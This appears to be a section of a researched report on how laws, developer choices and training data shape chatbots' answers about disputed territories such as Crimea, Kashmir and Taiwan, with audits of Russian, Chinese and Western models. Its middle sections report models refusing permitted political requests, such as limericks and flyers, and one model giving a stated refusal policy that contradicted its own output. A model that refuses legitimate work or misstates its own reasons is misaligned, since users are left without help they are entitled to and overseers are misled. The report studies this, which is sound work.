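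For some questions, the constitution alone determines which answer conforms. Russia has 89 regions by its own count, or 83 without the six it took from Ukraine. A model asked how many regions Russia has faces the same difficulty as a Chinese model asked about provinces, because answering "83" contradicts the constitution and answering "89" without comment asserts that Crimea is Russian. The city of Zaporizhzhia is a harder case because it is Russian territory under the constitution, even though Russia did not hold the city when it annexed the surrounding region.

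The criminal provision is narrower, because it concerns calls for action. Neither "Most states regard Crimea as Ukrainian" nor "Ukraine claims Crimea" is such a call. But Russian courts have interpreted the offence broadly. In 2017 a court in Crimea gave the journalist Mykola Semena a suspended sentence for a column that supported a blockade of the peninsula. A company lawyer who knows that case will see a legal risk in a model that argues Ukraine's side, even on request.

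These laws apply to a Russian chatbot whether or not its developer wants a status. They already give developers a strong reason not to contradict the official position, so the assessment would add a check and a reward to an existing duty. For Crimea, Russia has a mandate by general law now and may have a mandate by reward from March 2027. As published, neither requires a model to raise the subject or to answer when asked.

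### Officials who wanted an answer

Russian developers used that freedom to stay silent, and officials complained. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the president's Human Rights Council, said he was surprised that two Russian assistants, Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia, refused to discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk. They also refused to discuss the killing of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha in 2022. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* quotes him comparing them unfavourably with ChatGPT. He had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT but found both sides' opinions: "It's vague, but there's an answer."

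Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the question was the best the company could do for now. If the assistant had "answered badly", he said, the authorities would most likely have banned it. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to the kind of answer Fadeyev had praised. In his view, a child who asks about Bucha should get one answer, not a choice between sources. Earlier that month, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions.

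The exchange is evidence of official pressure to answer as well as to keep quiet. It is weaker evidence of pressure to take one side, because Fadeyev seemed content with a two-sided answer, though Ashmanov wanted a single one. The council also only advises the president and cannot order a company to change its software. Kraynov's reply explains why refusals were so common. A developer who might lose the whole product over one bad sentence, but only some goodwill over a refusal, will choose the refusal. If the new assessment marks refusals down, the official answer becomes the safest choice.

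### What tests of Russian models found

Researchers at Ghent University have measured how often Russian models refuse. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed replies from 14 American, French, Israeli, Chinese and Russian models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of a political figure. They covered 2,371 people and the six official UN languages, though not every model supports all six. The 156,486 replies come from 66 combinations of model and language:

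2,371 × 66 = 156,486

A separate model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia entry and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Only 3.3 per cent of replies were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and more often about people born in Russia than about others. Both also returned identical refusals to questions about different people, which Noels and colleagues take as a sign of filtering software around the model. For a question in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT returned a search link and a statement that many websites had information on the topic.

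The pattern is consistent with a company worrying about its home audience, but it doesn't prove that, because YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish and the evaluator sometimes counted a model as refusing when it didn't know the person. The study is also about politicians, activists and soldiers. It has no question about who owns Crimea, and its models date from 2024.

In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian policy analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi, audited several chatbots, including Alice, by asking them seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Russian claims about the war. In Russian, Alice mostly repeated the Kremlin's account. In English it declined to answer, and in one case the auditors saw it write a factual reply and then replace it with a refusal, which is the audit's clearest evidence of a filter overriding the model.

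The audit's percentages deserve less weight. With seven questions per language, a single answer moves a score by 14 percentage points. Policy Genome also chose its questions from Russian propaganda themes, which is sensible when looking for propaganda but gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. A small comparison that included GigaChat found a weaker slant than the audit's results for Alice suggest.

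The Ghent researchers found that Russian models refuse to answer in Russian, while Policy Genome found that Alice answers in Russian and takes Moscow's side. Both findings can be true, because a model can have a high refusal rate on biographies and a high endorsement rate on the war. The tested systems also differ. Alice is a consumer product with whatever search results, standing instructions and filters Yandex adds, whereas the Ghent data came from YandexGPT 4 Lite, an underlying model that programmers can call directly. That model was evidently filtered too, but not necessarily in the same way. A test of a GigaChat model outside its app could easily miss a slant that the company adds in the app, or show one that the app suppresses.

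The Ghent models date from 2024 and the audit from January 2026, so Yandex could also have replaced refusals with the official account in between. To find out whether the behaviour changed, researchers would have to put the same questions to an older and a newer version.

### India's rules on unity and sovereignty

India has no AI law, no register of models and no test that a chatbot must pass. The rule that comes closest to a content standard is Rule 3 of the Information Technology Rules of 2021. It requires intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting companies, to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing certain material, including information that "threatens the unity, integrity, defence, security or sovereignty of India". An intermediary that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

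The rule fits chatbots badly because Indian law defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits records on behalf of another person, while a model generates its own answers. If a chatbot company is not an intermediary, Rule 3 doesn't bind it, but the company also lacks an intermediary's legal protection and is liable for the model's output under ordinary criminal and civil law.

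Officials have nonetheless treated the rule as binding. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave an unwelcome answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for information technology, declared that the answer violated the IT Rules. On 1 March his ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to ensure that their AI models did not let users share content prohibited by the rules. It also told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable models to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days.

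If that version had lasted, the government would have had the power to approve or reject chatbots without published criteria. Developers protested, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had authority to demand permission. Chandrasekhar first explained that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirements to seek permission and submit a report. Companies may now offer an unreliable model if they label its possible errors. The new advisory kept the reference to the IT Rules and the accompanying words on unity and sovereignty.

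On territory, these words create at most a duty not to contradict India's official position. A model that says India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir hardly threatens India's unity, and Indian newspapers print such sentences every day. A model that argues for Kashmir's secession might threaten it. Developers have to guess where the limit lies between these two cases, much as they do in China, but India has no test that models must pass, and there is no known case of it punishing a company for what its chatbot wrote about a border.

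### The official map

The Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, as amended in 1990, makes it an offence to publish a map of India that does not conform to the maps of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Only the government can start a prosecution, and the prosecutor need not show that the map did any harm. A separate clause of the act, which covers words as well as images, punishes anyone who "questions the territorial integrity or frontiers of India" with up to three years in prison, but only if the statement is likely to harm India's safety or security.

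The official map shows all of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh as Indian, including the parts that Pakistan and China govern, and Arunachal Pradesh as an Indian state. A map with a dotted line along the Line of Control between Indian and Pakistani forces therefore breaks the rule, even with a note that the border is disputed. Anyone who publishes a map of India must assert these claims, and the only way to avoid this is to publish no map. This duty to assert meets the definition of a mandate more clearly than anything in Russia's AI law.

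India's official position has changed. In the newspaper column *Equal Earth, Unequal Lines*, the opposition politician Manish Tewari (2026) writes that government maps of 1948 and 1950 marked the boundary in the west, including Aksai Chin, as undefined. He says Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru ordered the old maps withdrawn in July 1954 and directed that new ones not mention any undemarcated territory. A model that presented India's 1950 map as current would now contradict the Indian government.

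A chatbot can break the map rule without stating any view on Kashmir. Suppose a user asks it to colour India's states by rainfall. The model writes a short program, downloads a boundary file compiled abroad, and produces a map in which Kashmir ends at the Line of Control. The map takes that border from the file without anyone deciding on it. It is unclear whether showing the map to a single user counts as publishing it, but a user who puts it in a report or on a website has published it.

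The rule makes no distinction between Indian and foreign publishers, so the same picture would break it whether it came from the Indian chatbot Indus or the American chatbot Claude. In September 2026 the Survey of India objected to maps used by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The objection was not a prosecution and concerned maps, so it is not evidence that India has asked Anthropic to change what Claude writes about Kashmir. However, a company that receives an objection about a border will probably check its model's answers too.

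That same month India objected to the new world map that the United Nations had issued on 1 July. The map showed Aksai Chin and Arunachal Pradesh as separate areas between the Indian and Chinese claims, and marked the line of control in Kashmir with dots. According to a footnote, the parties had not yet agreed on the territory's final status. On 8 September a spokesman for India's foreign ministry said that it had raised the "anomalies" with those concerned, according to NDTV's *India Reacts After New UN Map Shows Arunachal, Aksai Chin As Separate* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *New UN World Map Shows Arunachal Pradesh, Aksai Chin As Separate Regions* quotes the ministry's position that Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh must appear as on India's official map and that any inaccurate depiction is "unacceptable".

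UN maps carry a standard notice that they express no opinion on the legal status of any territory. India did not accept that this notice made up for the boundaries the maps showed. A developer who offers India a dotted border and a disclaimer can expect the same response. Using the Indian map in China breaks China's own map rules, so no single map meets both countries' requirements. Google has long handled this by showing Kashmir's outer border as a solid line to users in India and a dotted line to users elsewhere.

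## Positions that no government ordered

India's map law binds anyone who publishes a map of the country, but no Indian rule dictates what a chatbot writes about Kashmir. If an Indian chatbot still gives the official position as its own, either the developer chose that position or the model learned it from its training text. The developer may want the model to answer from a national viewpoint, or may fear a government's reaction to any other answer and comply before an official asks.

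A company that complies before any government order has also chosen its model's position. The motive still matters, because this company might change the answer if the threat of government action disappeared, while a company that believes in its national viewpoint would keep it.

### An Indian perspective by default

A deliberate choice of viewpoint should appear in something the developer wrote, such as a system prompt, a published policy or the guidelines for people who rate answers. If a law, a test or a contract required that text, the position is mandated. If the model gives the same answer without the instruction, training had already produced that answer.

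The best-known Indian example is unconfirmed. In February 2026, a purported system prompt for Indus, the chat app of the start-up Sarvam, appeared online. It reportedly makes an Indian perspective the default and treats Indian court rulings as authoritative. Such texts usually come from users who prompt a chatbot to print its instructions, and the output can be garbled or made up. The text would be more credible if several people extracted it independently, and confirmation from Sarvam would settle the matter.

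If the text is genuine, it matters most for Kashmir. In December 2023 India's Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to end Jammu and Kashmir's special status, and found that the region had kept no sovereignty after joining India. A model that relies on this ruling will describe Indian constitutional law correctly, but it is wrong to offer the ruling as an answer to Pakistan's claim, because Pakistan does not accept that an Indian court can decide the question.

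Sarvam also has close ties to the state. According to its *India's sovereign Large Language Model*, the government selected the company under the IndiaAI Mission to build a national model that can reason and is fluent in Indian languages. If the selection agreement contained a clause on territory, the Indian default would be a condition of state support and therefore mandated. Otherwise it is Sarvam's choice, though a company in that situation would know the government's preferred position on Kashmir even without a clause.

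Sarvam's public statements don't make its motive clear. Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reports that the company was concentrating on accuracy, usefulness, efficiency and "alignment with Indian needs". That last phrase could equally mean writing good Tamil or supporting India's position on Aksai Chin. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned in November 2026 that dependence on foreign models could make India a digital colony. He called for sovereign technology that works in Indian languages and by voice.

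The argument extends easily from technology to viewpoint. The developers of American models also chose defaults, without asking anyone in India, and an Indian user may reasonably prefer defaults chosen in India. But a model that runs on Indian computers and answers in Tamil can still write that India claims Aksai Chin and China governs it. Sarvam would need a further reason to state India's claim without attributing it to India. It would also have to tell its users about the default, since they can't normally see a system prompt.

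Indus runs on a 105-billion-parameter model. Anyone who could ask that model about Kashmir without the app's instructions would learn whether the reported prompt changes its answers.

### Refusals that follow other countries' laws

Advance compliance is hard to prove because it depends on the developer's motive. Yandex came close to admitting it in 2024, when its head of AI development attributed the company's evasive answers to the risk of a ban. Without such an admission, researchers can check whether a model answers more cautiously about governments that could harm its developer than about those that could not. If it is equally cautious about both, fear is a poor explanation.

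The largest relevant test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its decisions on users' posts, and funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them in English, from an internet address in Australia, about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no laws against such criticism or hardly ever enforce them.

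Two of the seven requests were for a satirical limerick and a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution. The models refused 14 per cent of these when the target was in a permissive place and 34 per cent when it was in a restrictive one. The other five requests showed no such gap. The models refused 41 per cent of requests for a political opinion in both groups, and more than 90 per cent of requests involving violence.

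The averages hide large differences between models. For eight of the ten, the Oversight Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
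| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals look like obedience to foreign law, but a model's stated reason is poor evidence of what caused its answer, as the Board stresses. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the king of Thailand and mentioned Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that it made no such flyers about any political leader, yet it produced all five requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

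A company-wide policy of appeasing governments doesn't explain the figures well. Google's two models behaved quite differently, although its business interests in Thailand are the same for both. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and has no Chinese customers to lose.

Training text could produce the same gap. News about Thailand often connects criticism of the king with arrest, so a model may learn to treat a request for such criticism as dangerous. Developers later train models not to put people at risk, which could strengthen the effect. Answers to one opinion question support this. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive place, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places. The Board says it can't determine the cause, but it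 suspects that weak differences come from training text and more consistent ones from later training.

The sample is also small. The Board chose the ten countries itself, and they differ in many ways besides their speech laws. It estimates that restrictive laws multiply the odds of a refusal by 8.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.8 to 27, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

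Taiwan fits the legal explanation worst. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests about it. Fear of Beijing doesn't explain this well either, because Beijing is unlikely to object to a flyer against Taiwan's president. More likely, the models associate the word "Taiwan" with political trouble and so refuse more often, whatever the request.

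One table in the Board's report shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, but according to the text, it refused none. The other averages add up if the rows for Google's and DeepSeek's models are in the wrong order. In that case, it was DeepSeek-V3 that refused a quarter, and China's mandate could partly explain its refusals.

The Board did not ask about territory. Its results show that a speech law in one country can coincide with refusals in another. But a refusal is not a position on sovereignty, and a model that won't write a limerick about Xi might still describe Taiwan's status accurately.

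### A Taiwanese model with Beijing's answers

An inherited position is easiest to recognise when it embarrasses the developer and can be traced to particular training text. Both are true of the chatbot from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy.

The academy put CKIP-Llama-2-7b online in early October 2023 and took it down on 9 October. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) reports that the model gave Xi Jinping as the national leader, the PRC's founding day (1 October) as the national day, and the PRC's anthem, "March of the Volunteers", as the national anthem. Global Times' *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023) reports that the model also gave "China" as the country Taiwan belongs to, and "the People's Republic of China" after reporters changed a setting that limits how many candidate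 words the model chooses from.

Nobody at the academy had wanted these answers. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports the academy's explanation that the model was the unfinished work of individual researchers and not an official product. It was meant to process Traditional Chinese text, for example on the people and events of the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge said that questions about the anthem and the national day lay outside the design, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations". The answers were consistent and, for a user in Shanghai, mostly correct, whereas "hallucinations" suggests random invention.

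The academy's president, James Liao, gave a better explanation. Radio Free Asia quotes him as saying that the researcher had converted training data from Simplified to Traditional characters. The conversion did not change the content, so the model learned a mainland chatbot's answers in Traditional characters. According to Global Voices, the data came from openly available collections, including a mainland set of example instructions and answers.

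The model's output about its own origins supports Liao. It included the claim that Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had jointly developed the model, which almost certainly came from example conversations written for another chatbot. Mainland content may also have come from Atom-7b, a Chinese-language version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researcher used as part of the model's starting point.

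Liberty Times reports that Lee Yuh-jye, an academy researcher who also works on TAIDE, blamed Chinese web content that reached the model through Llama 2 itself. That is possible but less likely to be the main cause, because Chinese made up well under one per cent of Llama 2's original training text.

According to Ting and Chung, the training text also included Wikipedia articles in Traditional characters and abstracts of Taiwanese theses. The mainland material still had more influence on the model's answers, so adding local text does not guarantee local answers. The mainland material may have had more influence because it contained examples of how to answer a question, which encyclopaedia articles do not.

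A researcher working in a hurry, on a budget of about 9,300 US dollars, used free data, and there is no sign that anyone in China tried to influence the model. Politicians still treated the affair as a security problem. Fan Yun, a lawmaker from the governing party, called it "cognitive warfare".

### One sentence in two scripts

American models can inherit Beijing's position too. NVIDIA's Bolt affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC when the sentence was in Simplified characters, but not when it was in Traditional characters or English. Ko converted the Chinese sentence character by character and changed nothing else, so the script alone accounts for the different responses to the two Chinese versions.

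The effect appears in questions about effective control as well as title. When Ko asked Bolt whether Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.67 in Simplified characters, 0.03 in Traditional ones and almost zero in English. "Yes" is wrong, because the PRC has never governed the island. Asked whether the Republic of China is a sovereign state, Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Traditional characters and 0.20 in Simplified ones. The wording of a question also changes the probabilities, but the gap between the scripts remains.

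Ko's search of Chinese web text suggests a cause. Among documents that mention Taiwan, 14.5 per cent of those in Simplified characters contained one of Beijing's terms, compared with 3.9 per cent of those in Traditional characters. Terms for Taipei's own institutions appeared in 4.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 11.4 per cent of the Traditional ones. The difference persisted among sites with the same type of address, such as ".com", so it isn't explained only by differences between Chinese and Taiwanese websites. There were also twice as many Simplified documents about Taiwan as Traditional ones.

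These figures measure only vocabulary, and more than four-fifths of the documents about Taiwan contained none of the terms. The collection is also not Bolt's own training text. But models learn Chinese from this kind of text, and in the collection a writer's script is a good guide to whose terms they use.

Bolt's later training on material from Chinese models could also have contributed. NVIDIA acknowledged that some of the models Bolt learned from promoted nationalistic narratives. The company filtered such material by keyword, but Ko could not establish whether the filters covered Chinese-language phrases. NVIDIA tested for unwanted bias only in English, so its tests would have missed the gap.

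If material from Chinese models did shape Bolt's answers, part of Beijing's mandate has spread to a company it doesn't bind. In that case, a Chinese developer trained its model to satisfy the regulator, an American developer trained on that model's output, and the American model picked up the position without anyone in the United States deciding that it should.

Inherited positions are also hard to remove. Ko tested versions of Bolt and a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed, and both still expressed the position.

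Ko's earlier test, in February, seems to point the other way, because some Chinese models did better by Taipei's standard in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English, while the difference for Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 was a single question. Ko suggested that DeepSeek's developers had deliberately tuned the model to carry Beijing's views to foreign readers. But the Chinese questions were all in Traditional characters, which may have drawn out what the model had learned from Taiwanese text. Without questions in Simplified characters, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

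### Korean, Chinese and Japanese models compared

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested whether models take their home country's side in disputes, as they would if they simply absorbed the views in that country's text. It covered four disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, using Bllossom from South Korea, Qwen1.5 from China, Rakuten's model from Japan, and the American models Llama 3 and GPT-4.

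Two of the disputes are about islands. South Korea governs the islets it calls Dokdo, which Japan claims as Takeshima. Japan governs the Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. The third dispute is about the legacy of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, and the fourth is about the women whom Japan's wartime military forced into sexual slavery.

For each dispute and language, Kim and Kim asked an open question, one that asked the model to answer as a historian, a true-or-false question, and a choice between two countries. Each model gave 16 answers per dispute, which human readers sorted by the country whose position they matched.

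Of the 16 answers on Dokdo from Bllossom, a Korean model, 12 supported Korea's position, one supported Japan's, and three were neutral or unusable. Answers from Rakuten's Japanese model were divided between the two countries' positions on the same islets, and they didn't favour Japan on the Senkakus either.

Alibaba released Qwen1.5 after China's Interim Measures had taken effect, yet on the Senkakus the model gave China's position seven times and Japan's six, with three neutral or unusable answers. Neither the mandate nor mainland training text had produced a uniform answer, although China claims those islands as firmly as it claims Taiwan. The developers may have concentrated on Taiwan because it is more likely to appear in an official test.

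Bllossom, a Korean adaptation of Llama 3, consistently favored Korea, while Llama 3 did not. The difference probably comes from the additional Korean training, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended that result.

These answers are also weak evidence about current systems, because Kim and Kim used four small models and GPT-4, all of which are now old. Their true-or-false and either-or questions also pushed the models to take sides, whereas open questions often produced a neutral answer. A user who asks an open question about Dokdo might see far less partisanship than the totals suggest.

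### Choosing Taiwan's text

Taiwan responded to the failure of Academia Sinica's chatbot by paying more attention to data. An editorial in Taipei Times (2023) argued that without locally collected text, a chatbot's answers on certain issues would stay "disputable and controversial". Global Voices reports that Keanu Hsieh, a social entrepreneur in technology education, wanted the state to count such collections as defence spending.

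TAIDE, the national model that the National Science and Technology Council began in April 2023, already followed this approach. Its developers added text only from Taiwanese sources: government documents, newspapers, university material, research papers and local publications. They released the first public version on 15 April 2024. According to the NCHC, Taiwan's national supercomputing centre, more than 6,000 people downloaded it in less than half a month.

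Taipei Times (2024) reports that when Meta released Llama 3 a few days later, the team retrained on data it had gathered over the previous 12 months and had a new version after four days of training and basic testing. A government that owns a good collection of text can therefore use it to retrain whichever foreign model is best at the time. But it can't see everything the foreign developer trained the model on, and positions from that earlier training may survive.

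Lee defended TAIDE in a Taiwanese magazine, saying that Taiwan is too democratic to ban Chinese chatbots and so should at least offer people an alternative. Experts quoted by Liberty Times doubted that Taiwan could compete with China's money, computing power, staff and volume of text.

The government has since tried to influence models built by others as well. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, promulgated in January 2026, directs the government to make more data available for AI. A clause quoted by Ko requires it to strive to ensure that training and outputs "sufficiently reflect the nation's diverse cultural values". The Ministry of Digital Affairs is also working on a public corpus of Taiwanese text for developers to train on. Its deputy minister, Lin Yi-jing, argued in 2025 that foreign models would carry a Taiwanese perspective only if Taiwan released its data to their developers.

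Whether choosing national training text counts as setting a position depends on the purpose of the choice. A developer who adds Taiwanese newspapers so that a banking assistant uses local words may unintentionally shift its answers on sovereignty, and that shift is inherited rather than chosen. TAIDE's backers wanted local text partly because they expected it to keep Chinese political views out of the model's answers, so the result was at least partly chosen, even if nobody wrote a sentence about Taiwan's status.

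TAIDE's developers selected texts mainly by where they came from, which is a looser method than China's, where developers must exclude a source when too much of its content breaks the rules. Taiwanese sources disagree with one another about sovereignty. Some writers hold that the Republic of China's sovereignty extends to the mainland, others hold that it covers only the islands, and newspapers report Beijing's claims alongside both. Training on these sources would probably produce a model whose answers reject the PRC's claim to Taiwan but don't follow a single Taiwanese doctrine. Government documents are more uniform, so a model trained on a larger share of them is likely to come closer to the official position.

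The AI Basic Act sets goals for the government but does not require developers to pass a test on territory. However, "sufficiently reflect" is open to interpretation, and if a ministry made it a condition of funding, the choice of training text would become a requirement about how models answer.

How well the method works is also uncertain. Ko notes that more Taiwanese text might improve answers in Traditional characters but not in Simplified ones. Asking TAIDE the same questions in both scripts would show whether the local text replaced what the model had learned earlier or was only added to it.

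## How to tell whether a rule causes the answer

A rule causes a model's answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Nobody can observe Chinese chatbots in a China that has no AI rules, so people who attribute an answer to the rules have to argue indirectly, from four premises:

1. Chinese models share an answer.
2. Models from other countries answer differently.
3. China's rules call for the shared answer.
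4. No other cause explains the pattern.

The first two are the easiest to check, but they don't prove much alone, because a model that learned Beijing's position from mainland text would show the same pattern.

### Forty questions about 37 places

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) is most directly relevant to the first premise. In April 2026 the Bratislava-based think tank asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and policy on Taiwan. CEIAS asked them in English and, four weeks later, in machine-translated Mandarin.

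Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 2 meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer about the other country, and a 3 meant that the answer barely addressed that country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. CEIAS counted both scores as significant insertion. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

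The first two columns of figures cover the ten most affected topics and leave out Taiwan. The last covers all 40 questions about Taiwan.

| Model | Developer | Ten topics, English | Ten topics, Mandarin | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
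| All four | | 24% | 59% | 81% |

Of the 160 answers about Taiwan, 130 had significant insertion. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then described the island's cooking as a component of Chinese cuisine.

All four models therefore often gave Beijing's position on Taiwan, but at different rates. Qwen did so in 39 of 40 answers and GLM in 20, although the same rules apply to Alibaba and Zhipu. A rule that fixed the answer would not leave such a large gap, so developers evidently have considerable discretion, and they seem to use it differently. Qwen had the least insertion across the ten topics in Mandarin but the most on Taiwan, which suggests that Alibaba treats Taiwan as a special case. CEIAS suggests that the models differ in their system prompts, later training or training text, but it could not test this.

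The experiment has several weaknesses. CEIAS asked each model each question once per language. It used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, but a reworded question might still have produced a different answer. No blinded human panel checked Claude's scores. The answer about food is easy to score, but one about Germany's policy on Taiwan is harder, because Germany has its own one-China policy and an accurate answer has to mention it.

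CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add system prompts or run altered versions. These differences can change the answers a great deal. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions differed clearly from those of mostly Western models, but answers from Amazon's hosted copy did not. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking followed the official line on Taiwan's democracy, while the chatbot on Kimi's international website gave a balanced answer drawn from web sources. Part of the gap between GLM and Qwen could therefore come from the hosts.

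An apparent exception to the first premise came a week after CEIAS's English run. Liberty Times' *反了！中國AI「通義千問」回答提問 判定台灣是「獨立國家」* (2026) reports that a user asked Qwen for a picture of a landmark in the country nearest to Fujian, the mainland province across the strait from Taiwan. Qwen replied that the nearest country was Taiwan and drew the Taipei 101 skyscraper beside a lighthouse.

The report relies on a single screenshot that somebody else posted on the social network Threads, and screenshots are easy to fake. If it is genuine, it is still weak evidence of how Qwen answers a direct question. The request presupposed that the nearest place was a country, and it never named Taiwan, so a keyword filter on users' messages would not have caught it.

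### Models from outside China

CEIAS tested only Chinese models, so its results can't support the second premise. The main study for that premise is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered subjects including Taiwan and came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

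When Pan and Xu asked the models questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The gap in accuracy was smaller. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. Between 8 and 22 per cent of the Chinese models' responses met that definition, compared with between 6 and 10 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT models. Some of these responses disputed the question or left out the main point, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

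These results support the second premise for refusals. They don't show whose position a model takes on territory, because Pan and Xu measured refusal, length and accuracy.

The size of the gap also depends on which models researchers choose. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones in four Chinese and four American models. The difference in refusals between the two countries' models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when they shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large. The 18-point difference also disappeared without two of the more permissive American models.

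The exceptions are more striking on territory. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that France's Mistral and Google's Gemini supported China's governance of Tibet, as DeepSeek did. In Ko's Taiwan benchmark, Mistral Large 3 passed four of ten questions in Chinese and three in English, while Grok 3 and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 each passed five in Chinese and six in English. These scores show that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers on Taiwan, though they don't show that Mistral and Grok took Beijing's side, since a neutral answer could fail the benchmark.

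Some exceptions may be effects of China's rules. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received grants from Japan's economy ministry, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about the Senkaku Islands, it acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that the islands had been inalienable Chinese territory since ancient times. If Alibaba trained Qwen to take that position to satisfy a Chinese regulator, the claim in Abeja's model comes from a Chinese mandate.

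A model built on another doesn't always keep the original's positions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Developers distilled a second model from it by training on its output, and the second model answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in such facilities. Testing the second premise therefore requires knowing which models each developer built on, as well as where the developer is based.

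### Answers that go further than the rules

The third premise is false if "call for" means "require", because neither the Interim Measures nor GB/T 45654-2025 prescribes an answer about Taiwan. Colville and colleagues reproduce 15 sample test questions that the standards committee appears to have written. One is about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, but none is about who holds sovereignty over the island. A model could refuse questions about promoting democratisation there and describe Taiwanese food without mentioning the PRC, and neither response would be a failure under any published rule.

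No Chinese rule requires a model to praise China when somebody asks about another country, such as Australia or Estonia, but CEIAS thinks answers that do this probably stem from the regulations. The regulations could be an indirect cause if developers unsure of the official test trained their models to fall back on official language whenever a question sounds political.

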